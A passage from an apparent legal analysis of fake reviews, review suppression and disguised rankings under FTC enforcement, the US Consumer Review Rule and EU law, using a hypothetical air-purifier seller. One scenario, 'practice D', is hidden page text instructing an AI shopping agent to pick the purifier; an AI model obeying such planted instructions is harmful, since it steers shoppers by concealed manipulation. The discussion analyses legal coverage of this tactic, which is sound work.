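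The FTC had already challenged most of these practices in individual cases. The five cases below all ended in settlements, so the facts are largely the FTC's allegations, which were never tested at trial.

**Cure Encapsulations** sold a weight-loss supplement, garcinia cambogia, on Amazon. Its February 2019 settlement, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Supplement Maker Settles Over Allegedly Fake Amazon Reviews* (2019), ended the FTC's first case over fabricated reviews on an independent retail site. The FTC published emails in which the chief executive ordered 30 reviews, three a day, from a firm that promised to raise the product's position in Amazon's listings. He feared that competitors would lower his rating to 4.2 stars, and wrote, "I need to be at 4.3 overall in order to have the sales." In Allouah and colleagues' experiment with AI shopping agents, the same 0.1-star difference raised a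 product's chance of selection by half or more.

The FTC challenged both the reviews and the weight-loss claims. The second charge mattered because the reviewers said they had lost up to 20 pounds, which no evidence supported. The company had to pay money, tell Amazon which reviews it had bought, and email its customers a government fact sheet stating that garcinia cambogia has little or no effect on weight.

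The FTC's 2020 case against **LendEDU**, a comparison site for student loans and other financial products, extended the record from reviews to rankings. LendEDU described its ratings as "objective" and "unbiased". According to the FTC's *LendEDU; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2020), it gave better ratings and higher positions to companies that paid, and added or removed companies depending on payment. LendEDU's employees and their families, friends and associates had also written or made up 90% of its 126 reviews on Trustpilot, and the FTC noted that all of these gave it five stars.

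The LendEDU case is the nearest precedent for practice B. LendEDU sold places in its rankings to other companies, while the purifier company owns the site and ranks itself first. That difference shouldn't help the purifier company under the deception test, because in both cases readers believe that nobody's money affected the ranking.

The FTC accused **Fashion Nova**, an online clothing retailer, of withholding less favourable reviews. The company used a review management tool that automatically posted four- and five-star reviews and held the rest for approval. According to the FTC, it approved none of the hundreds of thousands of held reviews from late 2015 to November 2019. The posted reviews could all have been honest, but the deception was the implied claim that they represented everyone who had submitted a review. Fashion Nova called the allegations inaccurate and deceptive (D'Innocenzio,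 2022, *FTC fines fashion retailer for suppressing negative reviews*). The FTC's final order of March 2022 prohibited the company from suppressing customer reviews.

**Roomster** charged people a fee to see rooms for rent on its site and apps. The FTC and six states sued the company and its owners in August 2022, alleging that they had bought tens of thousands of four- and five-star reviews for the app stores. The owners told the supplier to spread the reviews out so they would look "constant and random". The reviews buried warnings from real customers that many of the listings were fake. The company also promised "verified" listings, but when investigators submitted a listing for an apartment at the address of a US Post Office, Roomster published it immediately.

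The case against Roomster also included its supplier, Jonathan Martinez, who traded as AppWinn. According to the FTC, he accepted a permanent ban on selling reviews and had to tell Apple and Google which of the reviews were fake. Roomster and its owners settled in 2023, agreeing to a permanent ban on buying reviews or rewarding people for them. That ban is stricter than the general law, which allows rewards for honest reviews with proper disclosure.

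**Bountiful**, which makes Nature's Bounty vitamins, promoted new supplements with genuine reviews of its other products. Amazon lets sellers group versions of a product, such as different sizes or flavours, on one page where they share ratings, reviews and badges. In 2020 and 2021 Bountiful had Amazon group new supplements with established ones that had different formulas. According to an internal email quoted by the FTC, people did not love two of the new products, but sales "spiked the second we variated the pages". In February 2023 the FTC brought the case, its first about "review hijacking", the reuse of one product's reviews for another.

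The charge covered Amazon's "#1 Best Seller" and "Amazon's Choice" badges as well as the reviews. Bountiful denied deceiving shoppers and said it had used the feature to highlight similar products, according to Fox Business' *FTC alleges supplement company ‘Hijacked’ Amazon reviews to boost sales*, but the company's own emails make this account hard to believe.

Together, the Fashion Nova and Bountiful cases extended the law well beyond fake reviews. A seller can deceive buyers using only honest reviews from real customers if it controls which reviews appear or where they appear.

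### Rytr and the tools that write reviews

In September 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, a company that offered an AI writing assistant but had neither used nor sold finished fake reviews. The assistant had 43 functions for writing text such as emails, blogs and story plots. From April 2021, one of them was "Testimonial & Review". A subscriber entered a product name or a few keywords, chose a tone such as "convincing" or "funny", and received up to three drafts to copy. Unlimited output cost $29 a month.

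The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that the tool invented experiences. It turned the words "this product" and "dog shampoo" into a review by a thrilled owner whose dog shed less and had a shinier coat. It also wrote a review of a roofing company in the voice of a professional roofer who had used the firm for over two years.

According to Rytr's records, 24 subscribers each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services, and another generated over 39,200 in one month for "replica" designer handbags and watches.

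The FTC alleged that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, a doctrine that covers businesses that never deal directly with consumers. The doctrine comes from a 1922 Supreme Court case about Winsted Hosiery, which sold clothing falsely labelled as wool. The retailers knew the labels were false, but their customers did not, and the Court held Winsted responsible for supplying the means of fraud. The FTC also alleged that Rytr's service was unfair because it had little or no legitimate use and was likely to flood the market with fake reviews that buyers could not recognise.

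The commissioners voted 3–2 to bring the case. Ferguson, who dissented, argued that earlier cases under the doctrine had involved products that were deceptive in themselves, products with no lawful use, or false sales material. He accepted that the FTC can also pursue a supplier whose product has both lawful and unlawful uses, but only if the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. His example was a clockmaker that licensed its famous trademark to another firm, knew that the firm was using it to deceive buyers, and did nothing.

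Ferguson wrote that a review tool has an obvious lawful use, since an honest customer can edit a draft until it is accurate. The complaint identified no published Rytr review. He argued that if possible misuse were enough, the makers of pencils and printers would be breaking the law too. Melissa Holyoak, the other dissenter, addressed the unfairness charge. According to National Law Review, the dissenters also objected to the majority's view that the service had no benefits to weigh against the harm.

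Rytr settled without admitting the allegations and did not have to pay anything. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 16 December 2024 barred it from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. The ban would not necessarily cover a general chatbot that writes a review on request, because such a chatbot is not dedicated to reviews and may not be promoted for them.

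The order lasted a year. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 Ferguson, by then chairman, and Mark Meador set the order aside, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). Both were Republicans, and they were the only sitting members of the five-seat commission. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, called it the FTC's first action to implement the plan.

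The reasoning in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* mostly follows the dissents. The two commissioners found that Rytr had not written deceptive marketing material itself, that its product was not inherently deceptive, and that the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known of any illegal use. On unfairness, they found that the complaint did not adequately allege actual or likely injury, and that no evidence supported the claim that the tool had almost no legitimate use. They concluded that the original order corrected no violation, so it could not help consumers, and that it burdened innovation.

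Their argument about knowledge is strong against the complaint as the FTC drafted it, but the facts in that complaint could have supported a better one. One subscriber generated 39,200 reviews of replica handbags and watches in one month, and it is hard to imagine why an honest customer would need them. Another signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name. These numbers came from Rytr's own records, so the FTC could have argued that the company had reason to know what some customers were doing. The FTC would still have needed at least one fake review on a real shop page, and its failure to produce one, with so many to search for, is a serious gap.

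Because Rytr agreed to the order and to its removal, no court ruled on either theory. A later commission could bring a similar case with better evidence. Setting the order aside also did not protect people who post fake reviews written by AI, since the FTC said it would keep pursuing those who use AI to break the law.

### Limits on penalties and refunds

Under Section 5 alone, a company does not face a civil penalty the first time it deceives consumers. It usually gets an order to stop, and faces penalties only if it disobeys. At the time of the Bountiful announcement, the maximum penalty was $50,120 for each breach of a final FTC order. The purifier company could therefore buy its 400 reviews knowing that a first case under Section 5 alone would carry no civil penalty.

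The FTC looked for ways around this. According to the FTC, in October 2021 it warned more than 700 businesses that they could face penalties for using reviews or endorsements in ways it had found unlawful in earlier administrative cases. That approach depends on an earlier decision about the same practice, which makes it hard to use against new tactics such as review hijacking.

Refunds also became harder to obtain. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a federal court to stop a violation, according to a legal outline from NYIPLA (2019), an association of intellectual property lawyers. For years the FTC also used the section to recover consumers' money, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court held that the section does not authorise courts to award it. The FTC can still seek refunds by other, generally slower routes, and companies can agree to pay in a settlement,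 as Fashion Nova and Bountiful did.

The table gives the amounts in the five settlements. Cure Encapsulations and Roomster owed much less than the full amount because they could not pay it, but they would owe all of it if they had lied about their finances.

| Company | Amount in the settlement | Amount actually due |
|---|---|---|
| Cure Encapsulations | $12.8 million | $50,000, plus unpaid 2017 taxes |
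| LendEDU | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| Fashion Nova | $4.2 million | $4.2 million |
| Roomster and its owners | $36.2 million, plus $10.9 million in state penalties | $1.6 million |
| Bountiful | $600,000 | $600,000 |

Cure Encapsulations paid the FTC less than half a cent for each dollar of its $12.8 million in sales, all of which it made on Amazon. The FTC described Fashion Nova's $4.2 million as payment for the harm to consumers, though newspapers called it a fine. The only civil penalties in the table are Roomster's. Those penalties and the $1.6 million were payable to the six states that had joined the case, according to the FTC. Martinez paid the states another $100,000. In March 2024, the FTC announced that it was sending Bountiful's customers more than $527,000 in refunds.

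The FTC can seek civil penalties for a first violation of a formal rule, which avoids the main weakness of enforcement without one. The law firm FKKS noted this advantage in 2023, when the FTC proposed the rule on reviews and testimonials that became the Consumer Review Rule.

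## The US rule on consumer reviews and testimonials

The Consumer Review Rule, 16 CFR Part 465, took effect on 21 October 2024. Everything it bans was already illegal under Section 5, so some critics told the FTC that the rule was unnecessary. In the notice adopting it, the FTC (2024) replied that dishonest sellers have little fear of punishment when the agency lacks an efficient way to seek penalties. The rule also speeds up refunds, because the FTC can obtain them in one proceeding instead of two.

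The rule clearly covers two of the purifier company's four practices, the 400 bought reviews (A) and the disguised comparison site (B). It covers the paid forum posts (C) only in some circumstances and does not cover the hidden text (D).

### Businesses, reviews and testimonials

Most of the provisions apply to a "business", which means any person or company that sells products or services. A consumer group wanted the FTC to add advertising agencies, review brokers and reputation managers to the definition. The FTC answered that the definition already covers them because they sell services. It also covers anyone who writes reviews for a living. A customer who writes an honest review is not liable, even if a seller paid for it.

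The rule treats reviews and testimonials differently. A consumer review is an evaluation by a real or supposed consumer, published on a site, or part of a site, dedicated to receiving and displaying such evaluations. A star rating counts even without text. The review section of a shop's product page qualifies, but an ordinary Reddit thread does not.

A consumer testimonial is an advertising or promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the opinion or experience of someone who used the product. A forum post can be a testimonial if an advertiser paid for it. A review also becomes a testimonial when the seller copies it into an advertisement.

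The table lists what someone must know to break each provision. Civil penalties require further proof of knowledge.

| Conduct | Applies to | Knowledge required | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, creating or selling fake reviews or testimonials, 465.2(a) | Businesses | None | None |
| Buying fake reviews of one's own products, or spreading fake testimonials about them, 465.2(b) | Businesses | Knew or should have known | General requests to purchasers; hosting |
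| Obtaining fake reviews from insiders or their immediate relatives, 465.2(c) | Businesses | Knew or should have known | General requests to purchasers; hosting |
| Paying for a positive or negative verdict, 465.4 | Businesses | None | None |
| Reviewing one's own company without disclosure, 465.5(a) | Officers and managers | None | Testimonials where the link is already clear |
| Spreading insiders' testimonials without disclosure, 465.5(b) | Businesses | Knew or should have known of the link | Link already clear; general requests; hosting |
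| Asking staff or relatives for reviews that then appear without disclosure, 465.5(c) | Officers and managers | Depends on what they told the reviewer | General requests to purchasers |
| Passing off one's own site as an independent reviewer, 465.6 | Businesses | None | Consumer reviews on the site |
| Using threats or false accusations against reviewers, 465.7(a) | Anyone | For accusations, knowing or reckless falsehood | None |
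| Hiding negative reviews, 465.7(b) | Businesses | None | Criteria applied equally to all reviews |
| Selling or buying fake followers, likes or views, 465.8 | Anyone | Knew or should have known | Non-commercial use |

### Fake reviews and the hosting exemption

Section 465.2 bans fake reviews and testimonials only if they make a material misrepresentation. The FTC added this condition after trade associations complained that its draft would ban satire. The agency accepted that the draft could also have banned virtual influencers that do not deceive anyone.

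A broker who sells the purifier company 400 fake reviews breaks the rule even if the broker didn't know they were fake. The company breaks it by buying them if it knew or should have known they were fake, and it did know, because it ordered fakes. According to the FTC, buyers have no general duty to investigate the reviews they pay for, but clear warning signs can create one, such as reviews that arrive too soon after the purchase or refer to the wrong product.

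The rule has two exemptions for honest sellers and shops. A seller may send a general request for reviews to everyone who bought an item and need not check the replies, but it loses this protection if it writes only to customers it believes are happy. The rule also exempts "consumer review hosting", which means providing the technology that lets consumers see or hear reviews that others submitted. The online shop displaying the purifier's 400 fake reviews is therefore not liable under section 465.2 merely for displaying them, even if it invites reviews and calculates the star average.

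Some companies had asked the FTC to exempt only hosts with reasonable processes for finding and removing fake reviews, which would have given shops a reason to keep looking for them. The FTC instead made the exemption unconditional. It also rejected requests for new duties on review platforms as outside the scope of the rule. It said platforms still have "significant responsibility" for combatting fake reviews, but the rule does not enforce that responsibility.

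The exemption does not cover a shop that invents reviews for its own pages or a business that posts fake testimonials for its own products on its site. The FTC regards these reviews and testimonials as the business's own advertising, so in its view Section 230 doesn't protect them either.

The ban on buying fake reviews covers only reviews of the buyer's own business or products. It does not apply to a purifier company that buys fake one-star reviews of a rival, although the rule still covers whoever writes or sells them. The company would instead violate section 465.4, which bans paying for reviews that express a particular opinion of anyone's product.

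### Payment for praise and reviews by insiders

Section 465.4 applies even if the reviewer is a genuine customer, and disclosing the payment is no defence. The requirement that the review be positive may be implied. The FTC pointed to its earlier case against AmeriFreight, which offered past customers a chance at a $100 monthly award for the review with "the most captivating subject line and best content". A trade association defended messages that offer diners a $5 coupon for saying how much they loved their visit to a steakhouse. The FTC considered this an excellent example of an implied condition, because a diner could reasonably conclude that a complaint would not earn the coupon.

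A neutral offer, such as a discount for writing any review, does not violate the rule. Under the Endorsement Guides, the reviewer should still disclose the discount. Section 465.4 applies only to consumer reviews, so it does not cover a seller who pays a blogger or forum poster for praise.

Section 465.5 covers reviews by company insiders and their relatives. Officers and managers must disclose their position when they review the company's products. If they ask employees or relatives for reviews, they must tell those people to disclose the connection, and they must act if they learn that a review appeared without the disclosure. A company is not liable under this section merely because an ordinary employee posts an unsolicited review. The section covers spouses, parents, children and siblings but not friends, who wrote some of LendEDU's Trustpilot reviews.

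### Review sites controlled by a seller

Practice B fits section 465.6 almost exactly. A business may not materially misrepresent that a site it controls gives independent reviews or opinions about a category that includes its own products. The FTC uses "independent" to mean that the opinions do not come from a business that offers any of the products under review. If the purifier company's site expressly claims to be independent, no disclosure elsewhere on the page can correct the claim. If the site only implies independence, a disclosure may be enough, depending on the overall impression. The section also covers seals and badges that a company awards to itself through an invented institute.

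The FTC exempted consumer reviews from section 465.6 because retailers worried that they could no longer host customers' reviews of the retailers' own brands. A larger gap is that the section does not seem to cover a comparison site that sells places on its list, as LendEDU did, if the site has no product of its own in the category. The FTC would have to use Section 5 against such a site.

### Hidden complaints, fake followers and reused reviews

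Section 465.7 bans groundless legal threats, physical threats, intimidation and certain false public accusations against reviewers. It also bans a seller from falsely presenting the reviews on its site as most or all of those it received if it has suppressed any for being negative. The FTC had evidence that this was common, because its investigation of Yotpo, which managed reviews for online shops, found more than 4,500 merchants that automatically published only four- and five-star reviews.

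Sellers may still reject reviews for other reasons, such as obscenity or a reasonable belief that a review is fake, if they apply the same criteria to praise and complaints. State attorneys general warned that companies would use such reasons as pretexts for rejecting negative reviews. They asked the FTC to prohibit suppression even when it isn't based on ratings or sentiment. The FTC refused because it could not list every legitimate reason for rejecting a review.

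"Suppressed" means "not displayable", so sorting reviews is not suppression as long as shoppers can still find the complaints. A shop could therefore probably leave complaints out of an AI-generated summary without violating the provision, provided the full reviews remain on the page. The provision also covers only reviews of products the business sells, so it does not apply to platforms such as Trustpilot when they display reviews of other companies.

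Section 465.8 bans the sale and purchase of fake followers, likes, views and similar figures that misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose. It covers only figures that the public uses to judge influence. A consumer organisation asked the FTC to include engagement figures that people cannot see but that give an account an advantage with a platform's algorithm. The FTC declined, saying these were outside the scope of the rulemaking.

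Section 465.3 is empty because the FTC dropped the provision it had proposed there. The provision would have banned the reuse of reviews for a "substantially different product", meaning one that differs in a material way other than colour, size, count or flavour. Commenters disputed the definition, and the FTC could not resolve their concerns on the evidence it had. Review hijacking of the kind in the Bountiful case therefore still falls under Section 5 alone.

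### AI-written reviews and software readers

The rule does not mention artificial intelligence. The FTC's notice mentions generative AI only briefly, citing reports that AI tools make fake reviews easier to write as part of its evidence that fakes are common. The FTC did not need a separate ban on AI-written fakes, because a review by an invented customer misrepresents that the reviewer exists, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. There is no misrepresentation when a real customer uses a chatbot to draft an accurate review.

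The rule is harder to apply to a company that sells a review-writing tool. It bans creating or selling fake reviews, but a text counts as a consumer review only once a site has published it. The complaint against Rytr identified no published review, so it would have been hard to sustain under the rule too.

No provision requires the FTC to prove that a human read a review, but several definitions depend on a human audience. A message is a testimonial only if consumers are likely to believe that it reflects a consumer's opinion or experience. A disclosure must be easy for ordinary consumers to notice and understand. These definitions matter little for practices A and B but a great deal for C and D.

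In **Practice A**, the company violates the rule when it knowingly buys fake reviews that appear in the shop's review section. The violation doesn't depend on whether shoppers read all 400 reviews, glance at the star average, or ask an AI system that has processed them. This is a big advantage for the FTC, because it doesn't have to show that the reviews reached a particular buyer through a chatbot's answer.

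**Practice B.** Here too, the violation is the company's misrepresentation of its site. The FTC would need to show that the claim of independence is material, but not that any visitor believed it. The site is open to anyone, so the company could not easily argue that it addressed only software.

**Practice C.** Forum posts are not consumer reviews under the rule, so the FTC would have to treat them as testimonials. If the posters never used the purifier, the testimonials are fake, and the company violates section 465.2(b) by causing their dissemination if it knew or should have known they were fake. The FTC cited its allegation that Google asked radio presenters to record scripted praise of a phone but refused to give them the phone. A company that supplies the words needs a reasonable basis to believe they are true of the speaker.

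If the posters own the purifier and honestly like it, they are hiding only the payment. The rule requires disclosure only from insiders, and the FTC wrote that it does not apply to an influencer's disclosure of a brand ambassador relationship, so an independent owner who hides being paid $20 a post probably would not put the company in breach. Insiders include "agents" who promote the company, such as staff of an advertising or public relations agency. The company would probably be in breach if an agency employee praised the purifier in an allergy forum without disclosing the job.

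This is the rule's most important omission for chatbots that search the web, because forums and blogs often come first in the results, as Luo and Chen found. Section 5 still requires the independent poster to disclose the payment, but a first violation carries no civil penalty.

**Practice D**, a hidden line telling an agent to choose the purifier, falls outside every provision of the rule. It isn't a consumer's evaluation, and consumers who can't see it are unlikely to take it for a customer's opinion. It doesn't present the company's site as independent or create fake followers. Hidden text that imitates customer reviews would come closer to being covered, but it would still be hard to argue that it was published in a section for displaying reviews. Any case against D would have to rest on Section 5.

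### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The FTC sent warning letters about the rule to ten companies on 22 December 2025, the day it set aside the Rytr order. It did not name the recipients. Inside Privacy's *FTC issues warning letters for violations of consumer reviews rule* describes the letters as the agency's first public enforcement action under the rule.

The FTC's (2025) template for the letters gave the example of a company that rewarded employees for getting five-star reviews from friends and family and obtained reviews from people who had never used its products. Recipients had five business days to explain how they would comply. The letters were not formal findings that anyone had broken the rule, but a company that ignores one will find it hard to claim later that it did not know the law. DLA Piper (2025) took them as a sign that the FTC would look for violations of the rule, not just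 act on those it found during other investigations.

In April 2026 TruHeight agreed to a consent order with the FTC. On 11 May 2026 the Department of Justice, acting on a notification from the FTC, and the Illinois Attorney General sued Premium Home Service and its owner in a case that definitely relies on the rule. According to Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule*, the complaint alleges violations of the rule, Section 5 and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a law on consumers' financial information. The plaintiffs seek civil penalties, an injunction and other monetary relief.

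Reviews have also been part of larger fraud cases. In October 2026 a federal court halted Digital Forensics Corporation, which offered help to victims of sextortion, or blackmail over intimate images. The FTC alleges that the company and its chief executive took millions of dollars from consumers through false promises and deceptive reviews. The FTC does not need the rule to bring such a case, because it can still challenge deceptive reviews under Section 5.

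The largest recent settlement involving reviews is with the clothing retailer Shein. The FTC sued three Shein companies on 24 November 2026, and Shein agreed to pay $100 million. According to *Did you order from Shein?* (Richards, 2026), the FTC alleged that Shein's system automatically approved four- and five-star reviews containing certain helpful words, while lower-rated reviews with the same words went through extra screening that delayed or blocked them. Shein also allegedly suppressed reviews from shoppers who had returned their purchases and presented the rest as an accurate picture of buyers' opinions.

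Richards does not say whether the FTC relied on the Consumer Review Rule or only on Section 5. The alleged screening closely matches what section 465.7(b) prohibits, because Shein allegedly treated the same words differently depending on the star rating. It is less clear whether the rule's wording covers the exclusion of people who returned items. Shein could argue that it excluded these customers whether or not they were happy, but most people who send clothes back are presumably less satisfied than those who keep them. The state attorneys general had warned about this kind of substitute for negativity.

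The $100 million does little to show the penalty for suppressing reviews, because the FTC also accused Shein of late deliveries, poor customer service and unsupported claims about its cotton and its suppliers. The money is for redress to consumers, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*. Shein did not admit liability and said it disagreed with parts of the FTC's account. The settlement needs a court's approval.

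### The penalty for 400 fake reviews

The maximum civil penalty was $51,744 per violation when the FTC adopted the rule and $53,088 when it sent the warning letters. Venable's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule* (2025) expected an increase for inflation in 2026, but Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) still gave $53,088 in October 2026. If a court counts each of the purifier company's 400 reviews as one violation, the ceiling is

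400 × $53,088 = $21,235,200.

The company would almost certainly pay much less. To obtain a penalty, the FTC must prove more than a breach of the rule. Under section 5(m)(1)(A) of the FTC Act, it must show that the company knew, or that the circumstances fairly imply it knew, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it. Carelessness about whether a review was fake may be enough for a violation but not for a penalty. The purifier company deliberately ordered fake reviews, so the FTC could probably meet this test.

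The number of violations is also uncertain, because the FTC left the courts to decide how to count them. A court that treated the company's single order from the broker as one violation could impose no more than $53,088, which is still several times the 6,000 euros the reviews cost.

Under section 5(m)(1)(C) of the Act, the court must then consider how culpable the company was, whether it had done this before, its ability to pay, a penalty's effect on its ability to stay in business, and any other matters that justice requires. The company's deliberate purchase counts against it, while a clean record and a small bank balance count in its favour. Ability to pay can make a very large difference, as it did in the Cure Encapsulations settlement.

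If the court set the penalty at $500 a review, less than 1% of the maximum, the company would owe $200,000, a serious sum for a small company. But if the FTC caught only one such company in twenty, the average penalty across all twenty would be $10,000. The FTC could also seek refunds for buyers, which might cost the company more than the penalty if the purifier sold well.

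## EU and UK bans on fake reviews and disguised advertising

The US Consumer Review Rule leaves two gaps that help the purifier company. A shop can display the company's 400 fake reviews (practice A) without checking them, and the company can secretly pay independent owners to praise the purifier in forums (practice C) without risking a civil penalty for a first violation. UK law closed both gaps in April 2025, but the CMA had not fined anyone under the new ban by mid-October 2026. EU law bans the fake reviews themselves, but mostly doesn't require shops to check reviews, only to be honest about whether they do.

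### The three layers of the UCPD

The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) covers whatever a trader does to promote, sell or supply a product to consumers. A trader is a person or company acting for business purposes, or anyone acting on their behalf, such as an agency that posts in forums for the purifier company. The directive binds companies only through the national laws that member states pass to implement it. National authorities and courts enforce those laws.

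The directive's most specific rules are a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. According to the directive's recitals on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, only these practices count as unfair without a case-by-case assessment. An authority has to prove that the trader did what an item on the list describes, but does not have to prove that this was likely to affect the average consumer.

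Articles 6 and 7 ban misleading actions and omissions. A misleading action contains false information, or presents true information in a way likely to deceive the average consumer. It must concern one of several listed subjects, such as the results to expect from a product, its approval or sponsorship, or the trader's identity and connections. A misleading omission withholds or obscures information the average consumer needs, or fails to make a message's commercial purpose clear when the context doesn't already show it.

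Under both articles, the practice must also be likely to cause the average consumer to take a transactional decision that they would not have taken otherwise. Decisions other than purchases also count, such as rejecting a rival's purifier because of a fake one-star review.

The general clause in Article 5 covers any remaining practices. To show that a practice is unfair under this clause, the authority must prove both that it falls short of professional diligence (the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader in that field) and that it is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour.

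The choice of layer determines how much the authority has to prove. If it challenged the 400 reviews as a misleading action, the company could argue that the average consumer, who is by definition observant and circumspect, discounts anonymous praise, or that a rise from 4.2 to 4.3 stars would not change anyone's purchase. These arguments are weak, but the authority would have to answer them. Under the blacklist they are irrelevant, and so is whether shoppers read the reviews on the product page or heard about them from a chatbot.

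A drawback of the blacklist is that national authorities can't add new tricks they discover. The same list applies in every member state, and only the EU legislature can change it. The 2005 list had no item written for customer reviews, and the items that now cover them did not apply until 28 May 2022.

Outside the blacklist, national courts judge how the average consumer would typically react. Under the recitals, this is not a statistical test. The EU test has no equivalent of the US rule on a significant minority of consumers, but it adjusts to the audience. If a trader targets a particular group, the court considers the average member of that group. It does the same for people whose age, credulity or infirmity makes them especially vulnerable in a way the trader could foresee. A court might apply either rule to the purifier company's posts in allergy forums.

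### Blacklisted reviews, advertisements and rankings

Two of the relevant items date from 2005. Item 11 bans editorial content in the media that promotes a product for payment without disclosing the payment. It applies when a magazine or blog takes the purifier company's money and publishes the promotion as an ordinary article. Item 22 bans traders from posing as consumers or giving the false impression that they are not acting for business purposes.

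Item 22 would cover employees who post as ordinary customers, as Bell's employees did in Canada. It may also cover practice B, the "best purifiers" site, if the site looks like the work of a hobbyist or a consumer charity. Item 22 applies less clearly if the site openly earns money from advertising and hides only its owner, because it doesn't pretend to be non-commercial. The authority could still use Article 6, which covers false impressions about a trader's identity and affiliations, but it would have to show a likely effect on consumers' decisions.

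The EU's *Amendments to Directive 2005/29/EC*, which it adopted in 2019, added three more items on reviews and rankings:

- Item 11a bans search results that include paid advertisements, or products whose sellers paid specifically for a higher position, unless the site clearly discloses this.
- Item 23b bans stating that reviews come from people who used or bought the product without taking reasonable and proportionate steps to check.
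- Item 23c bans submitting false consumer reviews or endorsements, commissioning others to submit them, and misrepresenting consumer reviews or social endorsements, in order to promote products.

Practice A clearly breaches item 23c, because the company commissioned 400 false reviews to promote its purifier. Fake complaints about a rival are a less clear breach, because the authority would have to argue that damaging the rival promotes the company's own product. A court would probably accept that argument, though it isn't explicit in the item.

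Item 23c also bans misrepresenting reviews, so it covers honest reviews that a seller uses dishonestly. Fashion Nova allegedly published its customers' praise and held back their complaints, which seems to clearly misrepresent what they thought. Bountiful moved reviews from established vitamins to new ones, which probably counts as misrepresentation too.

Practice C is more difficult. If the forum posters never used the purifier, their endorsements are false and item 23c applies. If they own it and like it, they hide only the payment, which item 23c does not mention. An authority could argue under item 22 that a paid poster acts on the company's behalf while pretending to be an ordinary consumer. Article 7 is the safer route because the posts do not reveal their commercial purpose, but the authority must then show that knowing about the payment would probably have changed the average reader's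 decision.

Item 11a matters most for comparison sites. LendEDU, the US site that allegedly sold better ratings and positions to lenders, would have breached it by doing the same in response to European consumers' searches. The item applies only to results that answer a consumer's query, so a fixed list of the ten best mattresses seems to fall outside it. A site can comply with item 11a by disclosing that positions are paid for, whereas under the FTC's Endorsement Guides disclosure doesn't excuse selling them. A European site that sold positions, disclosed the sales and still called its ranking "objective" could comply with item 11a but break Article 6.

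### What sites must tell shoppers about reviews and rankings

Item 23b bans false assurances about reviews, so a shop can display unchecked reviews without breaching it if it never states that its reviewers are real buyers. The 2019 amendments therefore added a duty to Article 7 requiring a trader that gives access to consumer reviews to state whether it ensures that they come from people who used or bought the product, and if so how. Together, the two rules allow a shop to write "we do not check our reviews", but it can't stay silent or claim checks that it doesn't make.

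Most retailers would be embarrassed to put that sentence on a product page, which gives them a reason to check the reviews. But the sentence only helps shoppers who see it, and someone who reads a chatbot's summary of the reviews will see it only if the chatbot includes it.

Article 7 also covers rankings. A site that lets consumers search for products from different sellers must explain the main parameters that determine the order of the results and how much each one matters. Shoppers must be able to reach the section containing this explanation directly and easily from the results page. The duty applies even if the shopper completes the purchase elsewhere, so it covers comparison sites as well as marketplaces. Online search engines, as defined in a separate regulation, are exempt from this duty but not from item 11a, the ban on undisclosed paid results.

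The directive defines a ranking as the relative prominence a trader gives to products, "irrespective of the technological means" it uses to present, organise or communicate them. The shopper's query can be "a keyword, phrase or other input". Neither definition requires a numbered list or a search box, so a shopping assistant that answers a typed question by naming three air purifiers and calling one the best choice has presumably ranked them.

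The two duties in Article 7 are weaker than the blacklist because an authority must show that leaving out the information was likely to change the average consumer's decision. The directive treats the information as material, so the authority doesn't have to prove that shoppers need it. The effect on decisions is easier to show when a shop hides that it doesn't check reviews than when it leaves out the exact weight its ranking gives to delivery speed.

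### The EU's checks and penalties

The most extensive figures on compliance come from a "sweep", a set of checks that national authorities carry out at the same time. In 2021, authorities from 26 member states, Iceland and Norway examined 223 major shops, marketplaces, booking sites, search engines and comparison sites. The European Commission's *Sweeps* gives the results, which it published in early 2022:

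| Finding | Sites out of 223 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities could not confirm that the site did enough to ensure authentic reviews | 144 | 65% |
| No explanation of how the site collects and processes reviews | 104 | 47% |
| No information on how the site prevents fake reviews | 118 | 53% |
| No statement that it bans incentivised reviews or how it labels them | 176 | 79% |

The authorities concluded that at least 55% of the sites might be breaking the UCPD, and they had doubts about another 18%. The Hungarian competition authority (GVH) took part, and its *There are problems with consumer ratings all across the EU* (2022) concludes that many rating systems do not accurately reflect consumers' opinions. The sweep doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the authorities examined what sites disclosed and whether their checks looked adequate. A site with poor explanations may still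 have few fake reviews.

The sweep also came before the new review items and duties applied, so the authorities assessed the sites under the older, more general articles. The Commission has since coordinated sweeps on dark patterns, influencers, second-hand goods and prices, but none on reviews, so there is no comparable figure to show whether the 2022 changes improved the sites.

The results for hidden advertising are worse. In 2023, authorities from 22 member states checked 576 influencers. According to the European Commission, 97% of them published commercial content but only 20% systematically disclosed it. Among those who promoted their own products or brands, 60% did not consistently disclose that. The authorities marked 62% of the 576 for further investigation. These checks didn't cover anonymous forum posters like those in practice C, who are much harder to find and have less of a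 reputation to protect.

A sweep carries no penalties itself, so national authorities have to follow it up, and their rules differ in detail. The Dutch chamber of commerce (KVK) explains in *Online sales* that sellers may not pose as customers or post their own likes, and may pay for reviews only if the payment is disclosed. A seller that links to reviews on another site must be sure that they are genuine. Fines can reach €900,000. Finland's KKV tells companies in *Consumer reviews* that they need a justified reason to reject, edit or delete a review.

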